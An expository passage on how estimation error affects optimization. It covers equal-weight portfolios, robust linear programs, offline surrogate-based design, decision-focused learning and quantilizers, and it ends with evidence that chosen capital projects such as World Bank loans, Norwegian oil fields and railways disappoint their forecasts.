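DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that mean-variance optimization would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reach similar figures from a formula for large portfolios. If S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio and η is the number of assets divided by the number of months, the optimized portfolio achieves about this fraction of S:

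√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)].

With 25 assets and a monthly S of 0.144, the fraction is 27% after ten years of data, 57% after 50 years and 70% after 100. Yuan and Zhou assume that equal weights achieve 85%, which the optimizer would need about 267 years of data to reach.

The answer depends heavily on that 85%. If equal weights achieved only half of the highest possible Sharpe ratio, the same formula would give 36 years. That is still much more data than investors normally use, and expected returns may well change over such a long period.

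Yuan and Zhou prove that equal weights are very close to optimal with enough assets if a single factor, such as the overall market, drives all their returns and the remaining risks cancel out in a large portfolio. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal weights have the lowest possible variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. Each asset then has the same covariance with the equal-weight portfolio, so moving money from one to another can't reduce the risk. The paper suggests that many real datasets come close to meeting this condition.

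In such cases, equal weights outperform optimized portfolios partly because they are already a good portfolio. Equal weighting, or the 1/N rule, would do much worse if most of the available assets were bad. It also doesn't use the estimates at all, while a mild optimizer does, so the comparison doesn't test mild optimization.

### Constraints and blends

Limits on the optimizer are a closer test of mild optimization. A ban on short selling cannot raise the in-sample Sharpe ratio, because it only removes options. In Gelmini and Uberti's data, the ban raised the Sharpe ratio on new data in four of six datasets, for example from 0.14 to 0.25 for the S&P sectors and from 0.06 to 0.14 for US industries. It lowered the ratio in the other two, from 0.26 to 0.22 and from 0.42 to 0.22. The constrained optimizer beat equal weights in five of the six datasets, but none of these differences was significant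 at the 5% level.

Jagannathan and Ma explained in 2003 why a constraint can help even if it is "wrong", meaning that the truly best portfolio would violate it. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) summarizes their result for the *minimum-variance portfolio*, which minimizes risk and ignores expected returns. Banning short sales gives the same portfolio as allowing them but shrinking some of the estimated covariances. An optimizer tends to sell an asset short when its estimated covariances with the others are high, and the highest estimates are often too high. The ban therefore roughly corrects for estimation error without requiring a prior.

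Another approach is to blend an optimized portfolio with equal weights. Gelmini and Uberti found that blending equal weights into the minimum-variance portfolio raised its Sharpe ratio in five of six datasets, mostly by small margins. Yuan and Zhou found that blends can beat equal weights when there are few assets relative to the months of data, but not when there are many. For very large numbers of assets, they got substantial improvements by adding portfolios based on machine learning or known pricing anomalies, though they warn that these sources of profit may not last.

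Investors can also reduce estimation error by optimizing over fewer assets. Each extra asset brings new opportunities but also more quantities to estimate. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins, 2025) calculates how many assets to include given this tradeoff, and reports that portfolios of that size outperformed those using all the available assets.

There is good evidence that improved methods can beat equal weights in some settings, but Gelmini and Uberti found none that did so significantly in every dataset and on every measure. The optimizer's curse may also inflate published successes if researchers try many rules and report the best. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li raises a related concern about the choice of datasets.

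### Plans that use every hour

A *linear program* finds the plan with the highest value when value and resource use both grow in proportion to the amounts in the plan. Suppose a factory makes two chemicals and has 240 hours of mixing and 60 hours of drying available each week.

| | Profit per ton | Mixing per ton | Drying per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | $500 | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Chemical B | $400 | 4 hours | 2 hours |

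The best plan is 30 tons of A and 15 tons of B, for a profit of $21,000. It uses every available hour of both mixing and drying. This is typical, because if both had hours left over, the factory could make and earn more. When a linear program has a single best plan, that plan is always at a corner of the allowed region, where several limits apply at once.

Such a plan has no room for error. If mixing takes 1% longer than the model assumes, the plan needs 242.4 hours of mixing and can't be carried out. If the errors in mixing and drying times are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the plan breaks at least one limit 75% of the time. With ten such limits, the figure would be 99.9%.

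Tiny errors can also cause large violations when big quantities nearly cancel, as they did in the portfolio with weights of 635% and −535%. Suppose a tank can hold 10 units, and a plan adds 1,000 units and removes 990. If the inflow is 0.1% higher than expected, the tank has to hold 11 units, 10% more than its capacity. If the inflow is 1% higher, the tank has to hold 20 units, twice its capacity.

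In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how common this problem is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known collection. They examined what happened to the optimal solutions when the data changed slightly. Small changes could severely affect whether the usual solutions still satisfied the constraints, according to their summary in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002).

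Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then calculated *robust* solutions, which satisfy the constraints for every value of the data within a chosen range. For the factory, cutting both amounts by 1% would keep the plan within its limits even if every time were 1% longer, and would lower the modeled profit by only $210. They similarly found that the robust solutions to the NETLIB problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

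The modeled cost of the robust solutions was therefore close to zero. Their true cost is negative wherever the ordinary solution would have failed, by an amount that depends on which limit it would have broken. Breaking a limit on mixing time might mean paying for some overtime, while breaking a bridge's load limit could be disastrous. The NETLIB test used artificial changes to the data, so it doesn't show how often real plans fail.

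Robust optimization gives up some modeled value to stay away from the limits. Accepting a lower score does not by itself create that margin. For example, the factory could make 40 tons of A and none of B, for a profit of $20,000. This plan gives up almost five times as much profit as the robust one, yet it still uses all 240 hours of mixing and fails if mixing takes any longer than expected. A quantilizer that picked among the highest-scoring corners could have the same problem. The NETLIB result supports leaving a margin for error, but gives little support to mild optimization in general.

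### Designs chosen by a surrogate

Testing a new protein, material or robot can be slow and expensive, so engineers often train a *surrogate*, a model that predicts a design's value from records of earlier designs. They then search for the design with the highest prediction. In *offline* optimization, they can't run new tests during the search to correct the surrogate.

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides eight tasks for comparing offline methods. The tasks include finding DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein, superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and body shapes that make a simulated robot run faster. Each method gets a fixed set of past designs and proposes new ones, which a separate judge scores. For the DNA tasks, the judge is a complete table of laboratory measurements. For superconductors, it is another model, whose rankings had a correlation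 of 0.92 with measured values it had not been trained on. Results on that task therefore show how well a method's designs score on a better model, as with the judges for language-model scorers.

A naive search raises the prediction step by step, for example by *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly changes the design in the direction that increases the prediction fastest. Trabucco and colleagues say this generally fails because it leads to designs unlike any in the data, where the surrogate may wrongly predict very high values. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) adds that the errors build up as the search moves further from the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still describes poor coverage of the most valuable designs as the key difficulty.

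Staying close to the data avoids some of these errors but can give up real improvements. In a toy problem from *Design-Bench*, a design has two settings, x and y, and its true value is −x² − y². Suppose the two best recorded designs are x = 0, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 0, each worth −1. A surrogate that has learned how each setting contributes can combine the zero from each design into x = 0, y = 0, which is worth 0. A quantilizer that draws only from recorded designs can't do better than −1. In the toy problem, even plain gradient ascent found designs much better than any in the data.

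A *conservative* surrogate is one attempt to get both benefits. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains a surrogate not to overestimate unfamiliar designs near the data. During training, a search looks for designs with high predictions, and a penalty pushes those predictions down. The final search can then maximize the prediction with less risk of choosing an overestimated design. Some other methods train the surrogate to rank designs correctly, and others generate designs directly from a desired value.

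These methods change the estimates and then maximize them, so they are closer to shrinkage than to mild optimization. *Design-Bench* compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate how much true value a search gains or loses by stopping early on the same surrogate. It also often scores a method by the best designs in a batch of proposals. A method can do well on that measure even if most of its proposals are bad. That is fine for a laboratory that can test the whole batch, but not for someone who can build only one design.

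### Accuracy and audits

A surrogate can be very accurate overall and still give its highest score to the worst design, as in the earlier example of the planner with ten bad options. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate's choices are close to the best available in every possible set of designs if and only if it never ranks a design above one whose true value is higher by more than a small amount.

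They tested this on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every option, including 15,625 designs for neural networks. Across 432 fitted surrogates, the usual accuracy measure, R², was sometimes a poor guide to regret, with a rank correlation as low as 0.33. An audit was a better guide. Each round takes the design that the surrogate rates highest in a random pool and compares its true value with that of a fresh design. With 120 rounds, the audit's results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the surrogates' performance. The audit is useful because it is a small-scale version of the search itself, so the high correlation is not very surprising.

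Suppose a search will pick the best-looking of 1,000 designs, and an engineer wants 95% confidence that the winner will be badly overrated no more than 5% of the time. The engineer could test the surrogate's winners from 59 separate pools of that size. Finding none badly overrated would be enough. Testing designs at random would take about 60,000 tests without a failure, because the search may pick out even a very rare error. Checking for regret is harder than checking for disappointment. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any audit for regret needs a number of true evaluations that grows in proportion to the size of the pool, because the surrogate may have rejected a much better design.

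Choosing the design with the highest prediction from an audited surrogate, and then testing it, can work very well. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, this cut the number of true evaluations by a factor of 25, or by a factor of 14 after counting training and auditing for a search for 100 designs. This supports maximizing and then checking the result, at least when a failed test does no harm.

Ma and Zhao also describe what can happen without enough checking. The largest materials search of this kind screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability, and an automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these were misidentified or already known. Some of the mistakes came from identifying what the laboratory had made, so the case doesn't show how far the surrogate overestimated the crystals'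 stability.

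## Does training a predictor for the decision reduce the loss?

If a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to regret, one response is to train it on the quality of the decisions it leads to instead. Suppose a driver has two models for predicting travel times on two routes that actually take 10 and 12 minutes.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
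| True time | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Model A | 14 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 11.5 | 11 | 3.25 | 2 | 2 |

Model B is far more accurate, but it leads the driver to choose the wrong route. Model A's errors are large but equal, so they cancel when the driver compares the routes.

The usual approach, *predict-then-optimize*, is to fit a predictor for accuracy and then optimize as if its predictions were true. *Decision-focused learning* fits the predictor so that the decisions based on it are good, even if the predictions are less accurate. It tries to minimize the *decision loss*:

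decision loss = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the list of predicted costs, and w(·) is the best decision for a given list. The first term is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, and the second is the lowest true cost available, so decision loss is the same as regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) call it the "SPO loss", after the initials of their paper's title, *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*.

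A perfect predictor would eliminate both prediction error and decision loss, but reducing one conflicts with reducing the other when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose a highway takes 10 minutes in light traffic, 11 in medium traffic and 30 in heavy traffic, each equally common, while a side road always takes 15. A driver choosing between them predicts the highway time as a straight-line function of the traffic level.

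| Traffic | True highway time | Most accurate line | Line lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Medium | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Heavy | 30 | 27 | 24 |

The most accurate line, fitted by least squares, predicts 17 minutes in medium traffic, so the driver takes the side road and loses 4 minutes. The average loss is 1.33 minutes a trip. Lowering the line by 3 minutes increases the sum of squared errors from 54 to 81, but the driver then chooses the faster road every time.

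Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points and two curved cost relationships. Their decision-focused lines look nothing like the data but have no decision loss on it. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, adds that such examples bear on which data are worth collecting. In Liu's version, conditions vary from 0 to 8 and the better route changes at about 1, but the least-squares fit puts the change at 4. More data from around 1 would improve the decisions, while more data from above 4 would mostly improve predictions where the right choice is already clear.

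### Why decision loss is hard to train on

Programs usually train a model by *gradient descent*, which works like gradient ascent but adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Small changes to the parameters usually don't change the decision loss. If Model B's prediction for route 1 falls from 11.5 to 11.4, the driver still takes route 2 and loses 2 minutes. The loss stays at 2 until the prediction drops below 11, then jumps to zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Linear programs have the same problem, because their best plan stays at one corner until the predictions change enough to make another corner better.

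One way around this is to train on a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to minimize. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a surrogate called SPO+:

SPO+ = max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c).

In the two-route example, let g be the predicted time for route 2 minus the predicted time for route 1. The formula then reduces to 2 − 2g, or zero if 2 − 2g is negative.

| Predictions | g | Decision loss | SPO+ |
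|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11 | −0.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 11.1 and 11 | −0.1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 11 and 11.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 14 and 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ is never lower than the decision loss, and it falls steadily as the predictions get closer to the right order. It reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap, which leaves some margin for error.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes decision loss under certain conditions, mainly that the model can take any form and that the full distribution of costs is known, continuous and symmetric around its average. They also show that this can fail when costs are lopsided. In one example, two optional activities each cost 2 on average, so the best decision is to do neither. But each makes a small profit half the time, and the predicted costs that minimize SPO+ are zero for both, which gives no reason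 to avoid them.

Another solution is to use *differentiable optimization layers*, parts of a model that solve an optimization problem and calculate how the solution would change if the predictions changed. This works directly when the solution changes smoothly with the predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), explains that Wilder and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty for linear problems. The penalty makes the driver split trips between the two routes. With a penalty weight of 1, predictions of 11.5 and 11 minutes put 37.5% of trips on route 1. Lowering the first prediction to 11.4 raises this to 40% and cuts the average true time from 11.25 minutes to 11.20, which gives gradient descent a direction to follow. The penalty is used only during training.

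*Perturbation* methods get a similar result by adding random noise to the predictions and averaging over the resulting decisions. If the noise in each predicted time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute, Model B picks route 1 about 36% of the time. Lowering its prediction for route 1 from 11.5 minutes to 11.4 raises this to 39%, and the average loss falls from 1.28 minutes to 1.22. These methods work with any solver because they use only its answers. Reducing the noise brings the average loss closer to the real decision loss but makes the estimated gradients less reliable.

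A program can also learn a loss function. For each training example, Shah and colleagues calculate the decision loss for many predictions near the true costs and fit a smooth bowl-shaped function to the results. They then train the predictor using these functions as its loss. A later version shares information between examples, so it needs fewer of these calculations.

Decision-focused training can take a lot of computation, because many of these methods repeatedly solve an optimization problem for every training example. Mandi and colleagues describe a shortcut that stores past solutions and picks the best of them, solving the problem afresh only about 5% of the time. Missing data can be a more basic obstacle. SPO+ needs the true cost of every option in each past case, but a driver who records only their own trips doesn't know how long the other route would have taken.

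### Results on benchmark problems

Mandi and colleagues tested ten decision-focused methods on seven problems and compared them with ordinary training for accuracy. They ran each method ten times from different starting points.

One problem from Elmachtoub and Grigas is to find the quickest path across a grid with 40 road segments. A linear model, trained on 1,000 examples, predicts each segment's travel time from five features. The researchers vary how curved the true relationship between the features and travel time is by changing its degree. At degree 1 the relationship is a straight line, so the model can match it exactly, and the fit worsens as the degree rises.

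| Degree | Lowest regret | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | SPO+ was slightly worse, the rest considerably worse |
| 2 | Ordinary training and SPO+ | |
| 4 | A perturbation method | Another perturbation method and SPO+ were close behind |
| 6 | A perturbation method | SPO+ and the quadratic penalty were close behind |
| 8 | A perturbation method | Nine of the ten decision-focused methods beat ordinary training |

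Decision-focused training did less well on a portfolio problem, in which the limit on risk is quadratic. Ordinary training did very well, and SPO+ did only slightly better, except at degree 1, where it did no better. Four other decision-focused methods, including both perturbation methods that had won on the grid, did worse than ordinary training. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these methods don't suit quadratic constraints.

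In a third problem, a neural network predicts how hard each tile is to cross from terrain maps in the video game Warcraft II. Ordinary training led to significantly worse paths than the decision-focused methods that were tested. Two other decision-focused methods needed too much computing power to test.

The grid and portfolio data are artificial, and at high degrees the linear model is deliberately too simple, so a more flexible model might help more than decision-focused training. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested one on the grid problem, a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With 5,000 training examples, a random forest trained for accuracy did about as well as a linear model trained with SPO+. With 1,000 examples and a strongly curved relationship, the SPO+ linear model did much better. Decision-focused training therefore seems most useful when there isn't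 enough data to fit a model that can match the real relationship.

Decision-focused training doesn't always help when data are scarce, though. Mandi and colleagues mention a project to learn which delivery routes were preferred, where it did no better than ordinary training. The researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

### When does accurate fitting win?

Theoretical results are similar. Hu, Kallus and Mao showed that when the model can represent the true relationship, training for accuracy reduces regret to zero faster than minimizing decision loss does. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) describes this result and concludes that decision-focused methods probably help most when the model is wrong. The best guarantee it reports for SPO+ also assumes that the model is right. That guarantee limits regret to a multiple of n^(−1/4), where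 n is the number of training examples, so halving the limit takes 16 times as much data.

Liu attributes the slower learning to the information that decision loss discards. In heavy traffic, the highway takes 30 minutes and the side road takes 15. Predicting 16 minutes for the highway has the same decision loss as predicting 60, because both send the driver to the side road. Squared error uses the exact time, which helps fit the whole line if the true relationship is linear.

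If the model is wrong, this advantage disappears. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares three approaches as the amount of data grows. The first fits a model for accuracy, the second fits the same model for the decision, and the third is the sample average approximation from earlier, which doesn't assume a model. Fitting for accuracy is best in the long run and the sample average is worst when the model is right, but the order reverses when the model is wrong. In that case, only the sample average is sure to reach zero regret, and fitting for the decision leaves no more regret than fitting for accuracy.

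In the highway example, the least-squares line will still lose 1.33 minutes a trip however many trips the driver records. A decision-focused line can reduce that loss to zero, but only because there happens to be a line that gets all three decisions right. The driver could also average the recorded times separately for light, medium and heavy traffic. That would work for any relationship between traffic and travel time, but it would need far too much data if there were thousands of traffic conditions.

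*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) calls a correct model "a case that is rarely seen in reality" and says the question is how wrong the model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that fitting for the decision reduces the two largest terms in the regret when the model is wrong, but that fitting for accuracy can still be better when the model is nearly right. A small flaw in the model is not enough reason to switch to fitting for the decision. The practical test is to train the predictor both ways and compare the decisions on new data.

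### Overfitting the decision loss

A model can also overfit the decision loss. Suppose the two routes take 10 and 12 minutes on average, but each day's times vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Route 2 is then faster on about 39% of days. A very flexible model could memorize which route was faster on each training day and so reach a decision loss of zero. Always taking route 1 is the best possible rule for new days, but its decision loss on the training data would be about 1.9 minutes a day. If the flexible model then picked route 2 at random on 39% of new days, its trips would take an average of 0.8 minutes longer than under that rule.

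This is the optimizer's curse applied to a choice among models. Schutte and colleagues proposed alternative losses in 2024 that make sample-based estimates of regret more robust, according to *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026).

*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows overfitting in a toy problem where training was meant to steer the model away from one particular decision. In some runs, the model stopped making that decision on the training examples, but it usually kept making it on some examples in separate data. Restraining the predicted costs during training, a form of *regularization*, consistently lowered regret.

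*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* addresses a different weakness. Most methods minimize only the average regret, and a model that loses 1 minute on every trip has the same average as one that loses 20 minutes on 5% of trips and nothing on the rest. The paper's method instead minimizes the average regret over the worst cases. For the worst 5% of trips, that average is 1 minute for the first model and 20 for the second.

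### Scheduling health calls in India

One of the best-known applications is a program in India that sends mothers recorded phone messages with health information. Some mothers gradually stop listening. Health workers can call and encourage them to keep listening, but they don't have time to call everyone.

Researchers treat this as a *restless bandit* problem. Each mother is either listening or not, and this can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls her. A model predicts how likely these changes are with and without a call, and a program uses the predictions to decide whom to call. The right choice depends on how much difference each call would make. If a mother would listen 80% of the time either way, a very precise prediction for her is of little use as long as the program doesn't call her.

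*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) compared ordinary and decision-focused training in experiments. Ordinary training gave the most accurate predictions, but decision-focused training led to better schedules on both of the paper's measures in every setting tested. In one comparison, the decision-focused schedule led mothers to listen to 50 more messages in total than they would have without calls. Its advantage over ordinary training was larger when there were fewer past records, unlike in the delivery project.

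Researchers have since used decision-focused learning in the field. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) covers five years of the wider SAHELI project, which has used restless bandits since 2020. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports that interventions chosen with AI predictions also improved mothers' health behavior. Good results from such a program don't alone show that decision-focused training helped, because a predictor trained for accuracy could also produce a good schedule. The most informative test is to schedule calls for two similar groups of mothers by the same rule, using a predictor trained for the decision in one group and a predictor trained for accuracy in the other.

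### Does it remove the optimizer's curse?

Decision-focused training aims to reduce regret, while the optimizer's curse is about disappointment. The highway example shows how much the two can differ. The next table gives average minutes per trip and adds a third line, which predicts 14, 14.6 and 15.2 minutes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Because shorter trips are better, disappointment here is the true time minus the predicted time.

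| Line | Predicted time of chosen route | True time | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 12.3 | 13.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lowered by 3 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Third line | 14.5 | 12.0 | −2.5 | 0 |

Lowering the line eliminates the regret but doesn't reduce the disappointment. The third line also leads to the correct decision every time, but the trips chosen with it turn out 2.5 minutes shorter than predicted. Both lines have a decision loss of zero, so training on decision loss could produce either one.

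Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that when a model predicts the cost of every option, multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged. Predictions of 1.4 and 1.6 minutes for the two routes are as good as 14 and 16 for choosing between them, but they would be useless for deciding when to leave home.

Training for the decision can even make the forecasts more optimistic. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) found that one natural decision loss "artificially inflates the predictions" for items with high rewards. These are the items an optimizer is most likely to choose, so the inflation adds to the disappointment. The paper adjusts the loss to stabilize training and adds a squared-error penalty. Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise suggest combining decision loss with squared error to avoid strange-looking predictions. Adding squared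 error should make the forecasts more realistic but may make the decisions slightly worse.

SPO+ does give an accurate forecast in one case. Under the conditions of Elmachtoub and Grigas's proof, the predictions that minimize SPO+ are the true average costs, so a chooser who used them would have no expected disappointment. But least squares gives the same predictions under those conditions, so decision-focused training has no advantage there. The proof no longer applies when the model is too simple, which is when decision-focused training is most useful.

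(The word "calibration" can be misleading here. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021), it means that a nearly minimal SPO+ loss guarantees a nearly minimal decision loss. It doesn't mean that predicted costs match real ones on average.)

Someone who needs both a good choice and a realistic budget can use a decision-focused predictor to choose and a second model, fitted to the results of past choices, to forecast the result.

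### Does it make mild optimization more costly?

If decision-focused training makes the top-ranked options more reliable, giving them up should cause a larger loss. This is an inference from the earlier bell-curve model, and none of the studies above tests it.

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 options whose true values have a standard deviation of one. The first row repeats the original result, where the estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. In the second row, better training raises the correlation to 0.9. In the third, the predictor always gives the best option the highest estimate but ranks the others at random.

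| Predictor | True value, argmax | True value, 10% quantilizer | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.29 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Better for all options | 2.92 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Perfect at the top, random below | 3.24 | 0.03 | 3.21 |

In the second row, the better predictor helps both rules, but it helps argmax more, so the true value lost by quantilizing rises by about a quarter.

The third predictor has no decision loss, because decision loss depends only on the option that argmax picks. But the quantilizer draws from the top 100 options, and 99 of those are there by chance, so it does much worse than with the original predictor. Real training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but a predictor trained purely for argmax could work poorly for a mild optimizer. Some methods in the survey by Mandi and colleagues train the predictor to rank a whole set of solutions correctly, which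 should suit a quantilizer better.

A more direct solution would be to train the predictor on the average true value of the options the quantilizer picks. Perturbation methods do something similar by averaging over randomized choices during training, but they normally switch to argmax afterwards.

Decision-focused training also makes the modeled cost harder to interpret. If multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the decision loss unchanged, the modeled cost of the same quantilizer could be 1 or 10, depending on the scale of the predictions. To find out how much mild optimization loses, an analyst would have to compare the true results of mild and full optimization, or first convert the predictions into realistic forecasts.

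## Why do chosen capital projects disappoint?

Companies, governments and lenders keep records of what they expected from the projects they approved and what they got. In most of these records, the results are worse on average than the forecasts. The optimizer's curse would produce that pattern, but so would planners who are too hopeful or promoters who exaggerate, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

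### From oil leases to organizations

In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They argued that the company that wins a lease has usually overestimated the oil. Suppose a lease is worth $10 million, and each company's estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of $3 million. If every company bids its own estimate, the winning bid averages $11.7 million with two bidders and $14.6 million with ten. The engineers advised companies to bid less when they had more rivals or poorer information.

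Brown made a similar point in a 1974 note about a company with no rivals. A company might have 100 proposals that will all return 10%. Its analysts estimate 8% for half of them and 12% for the other half, and the company funds only those at 12%. An auditor who later checks the funded projects will find that every estimate was two percentage points too high, and may conclude that the analysts are too optimistic. But their 100 estimates were right on average. The auditor has no results for the 50 proposals they underestimated.

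Harrison and March's 1984 article, "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises", made this a general argument about organizations. An organization that picks the best-looking of several options should expect more disappointments than pleasant surprises. These disappointments result from choosing intelligently from imperfect estimates, so they don't show that anyone estimated or chose badly.

Many organizations don't compare all their options at once. In March and Richard Cyert's theory of the firm, an organization satisfices, meaning that it searches until an option seems to reach its *aspiration level*. It searches harder when results fall short. Satisficing also produces disappointment. The table assumes that true values and errors both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

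| Aspiration level | Options examined, on average | Average estimate of accepted option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.51 | 1.75 |

An organization with an aspiration level of 1 accepts only options with estimates of at least 1, but gets 0.92 on average. If it then raises the level to 2, its projects improve to 1.32, but the average disappointment, which is the gap between forecast and result, also rises from 0.92 to 1.32. Someone who looked only at that gap would think the organization was getting worse. A company that rewards managers for meeting their forecasts could therefore encourage them to consider fewer projects, which would reduce both the disappointment and the value of the projects they choose.

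### World Bank projects

Pohl and Mihaljek (1992), in *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice*, compared two sets of estimates for 1,015 World Bank projects, mostly in farming, transport and energy. Bank staff had calculated each project's economic rate of return, its yearly return to the country as a whole, before approval and again when construction was complete, usually five to ten years later. The average fell from 22% to 16%.

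The Bank rarely financed a project with an appraised return below 10%, but a quarter of the projects had a re-estimated return below that level, and 8% of the projects had one that was zero or negative. The most extreme case was a seed project in India, which had an appraised return of 158% and a re-estimated return of 11%.

Late or expensive construction seems to explain little of this. The projects took six years on average instead of the expected four, and cost 22% more than planned in nominal dollars. But after adjusting for unexpected inflation, the average project cost 6% less than planned. Delays and real cost overruns were at most weakly related to which projects' returns fell.

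Pohl and Mihaljek also fitted a line to the results:

re-estimated return = 5.88 + 0.44 × appraised return.

This is a response curve for real projects. It predicts almost no disappointment for a project with an appraised return of 10%, but a drop to 19% for one with an appraised return of 30%. The slope differs a lot between sectors. (The sector figures also adjust for region, inflation and other factors.)

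| Sector | Projects | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,015 | 0.44 |
| Agriculture | 411 | 0.21 |
| Industry | 56 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 216 | 0.61 |
| Transport | 310 | 0.67 |

Individual projects are scattered widely around the line, and the appraised return explains only 19% of the variation in the re-estimated return. The re-estimates are partly forecasts, because most of a project's working life is still ahead when construction ends. If staff repeated a mistake from the original appraisal, such as an inflated crop price, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

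### Oil fields

In 2008, Begg and Bratvold argued that selection would make oil and gas portfolios disappoint even if every forecast were unbiased. Norway has unusually good data for checking such forecasts because oil companies must give the government their production forecasts when they decide to develop a field. Each forecast should include an average, a low estimate that production has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. For *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained these confidential forecasts for fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They could compare the forecasts with the first four years of production for 32 fields.

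| Actual production | Share expected if forecasts were sound | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% |
| Below the central estimate | 50% | 84% |
| Between the low and high estimates | 80% | 31% |

*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) examined a larger sample of 71 fields and found a less extreme pattern. Production over the first five years was about 20% below forecast, and almost 70% of fields were behind after four years. Both studies start the forecasts from the year production actually began, so they leave out the effect of late starts. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) included those delays and found that production by the end of the second forecast year was only about 60% of the forecast.

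The shortfall disappears after about ten years, but this doesn't show that the original forecasts were right, because by then companies have abandoned some of the worst fields and invested more in the best ones. Early production is also worth more, because companies discount later income by around 8% to 10% a year.

Norway isn't unusual in this. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace of nearly 150 major projects, which together delivered about 75% of their forecast production.

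### Railways and roads

The best-known transport studies are by Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. In 2002, they reported that 258 transport projects had cost an average of 28% more than forecast. In 2005, they found that new railways had attracted only about half the passengers forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of 50% as common. But a review of 21 studies found average overruns ranging from zero to 50%.

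New roads were an exception in the 2005 study, with traffic averaging about 10% more than forecast. A general habit of exaggerating forecasts should have produced a shortfall, and so should selection, if planners chose roads because of their traffic forecasts. Perhaps traffic forecasts had little influence on which roads governments built, or a tendency to underestimate traffic outweighed the other effects.

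### Selection, optimism or deception?

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that promoters often mislead the people who decide. A city that wants a railway has to compete for money, which is easier to win with a low cost estimate and a high passenger forecast. In 2009, Flyvbjerg wrote that if honest mistakes were the cause, "we would expect a less biased distribution of errors in forecasts around zero". He and his colleagues also found that cost forecasts had not improved over many decades, although honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes.

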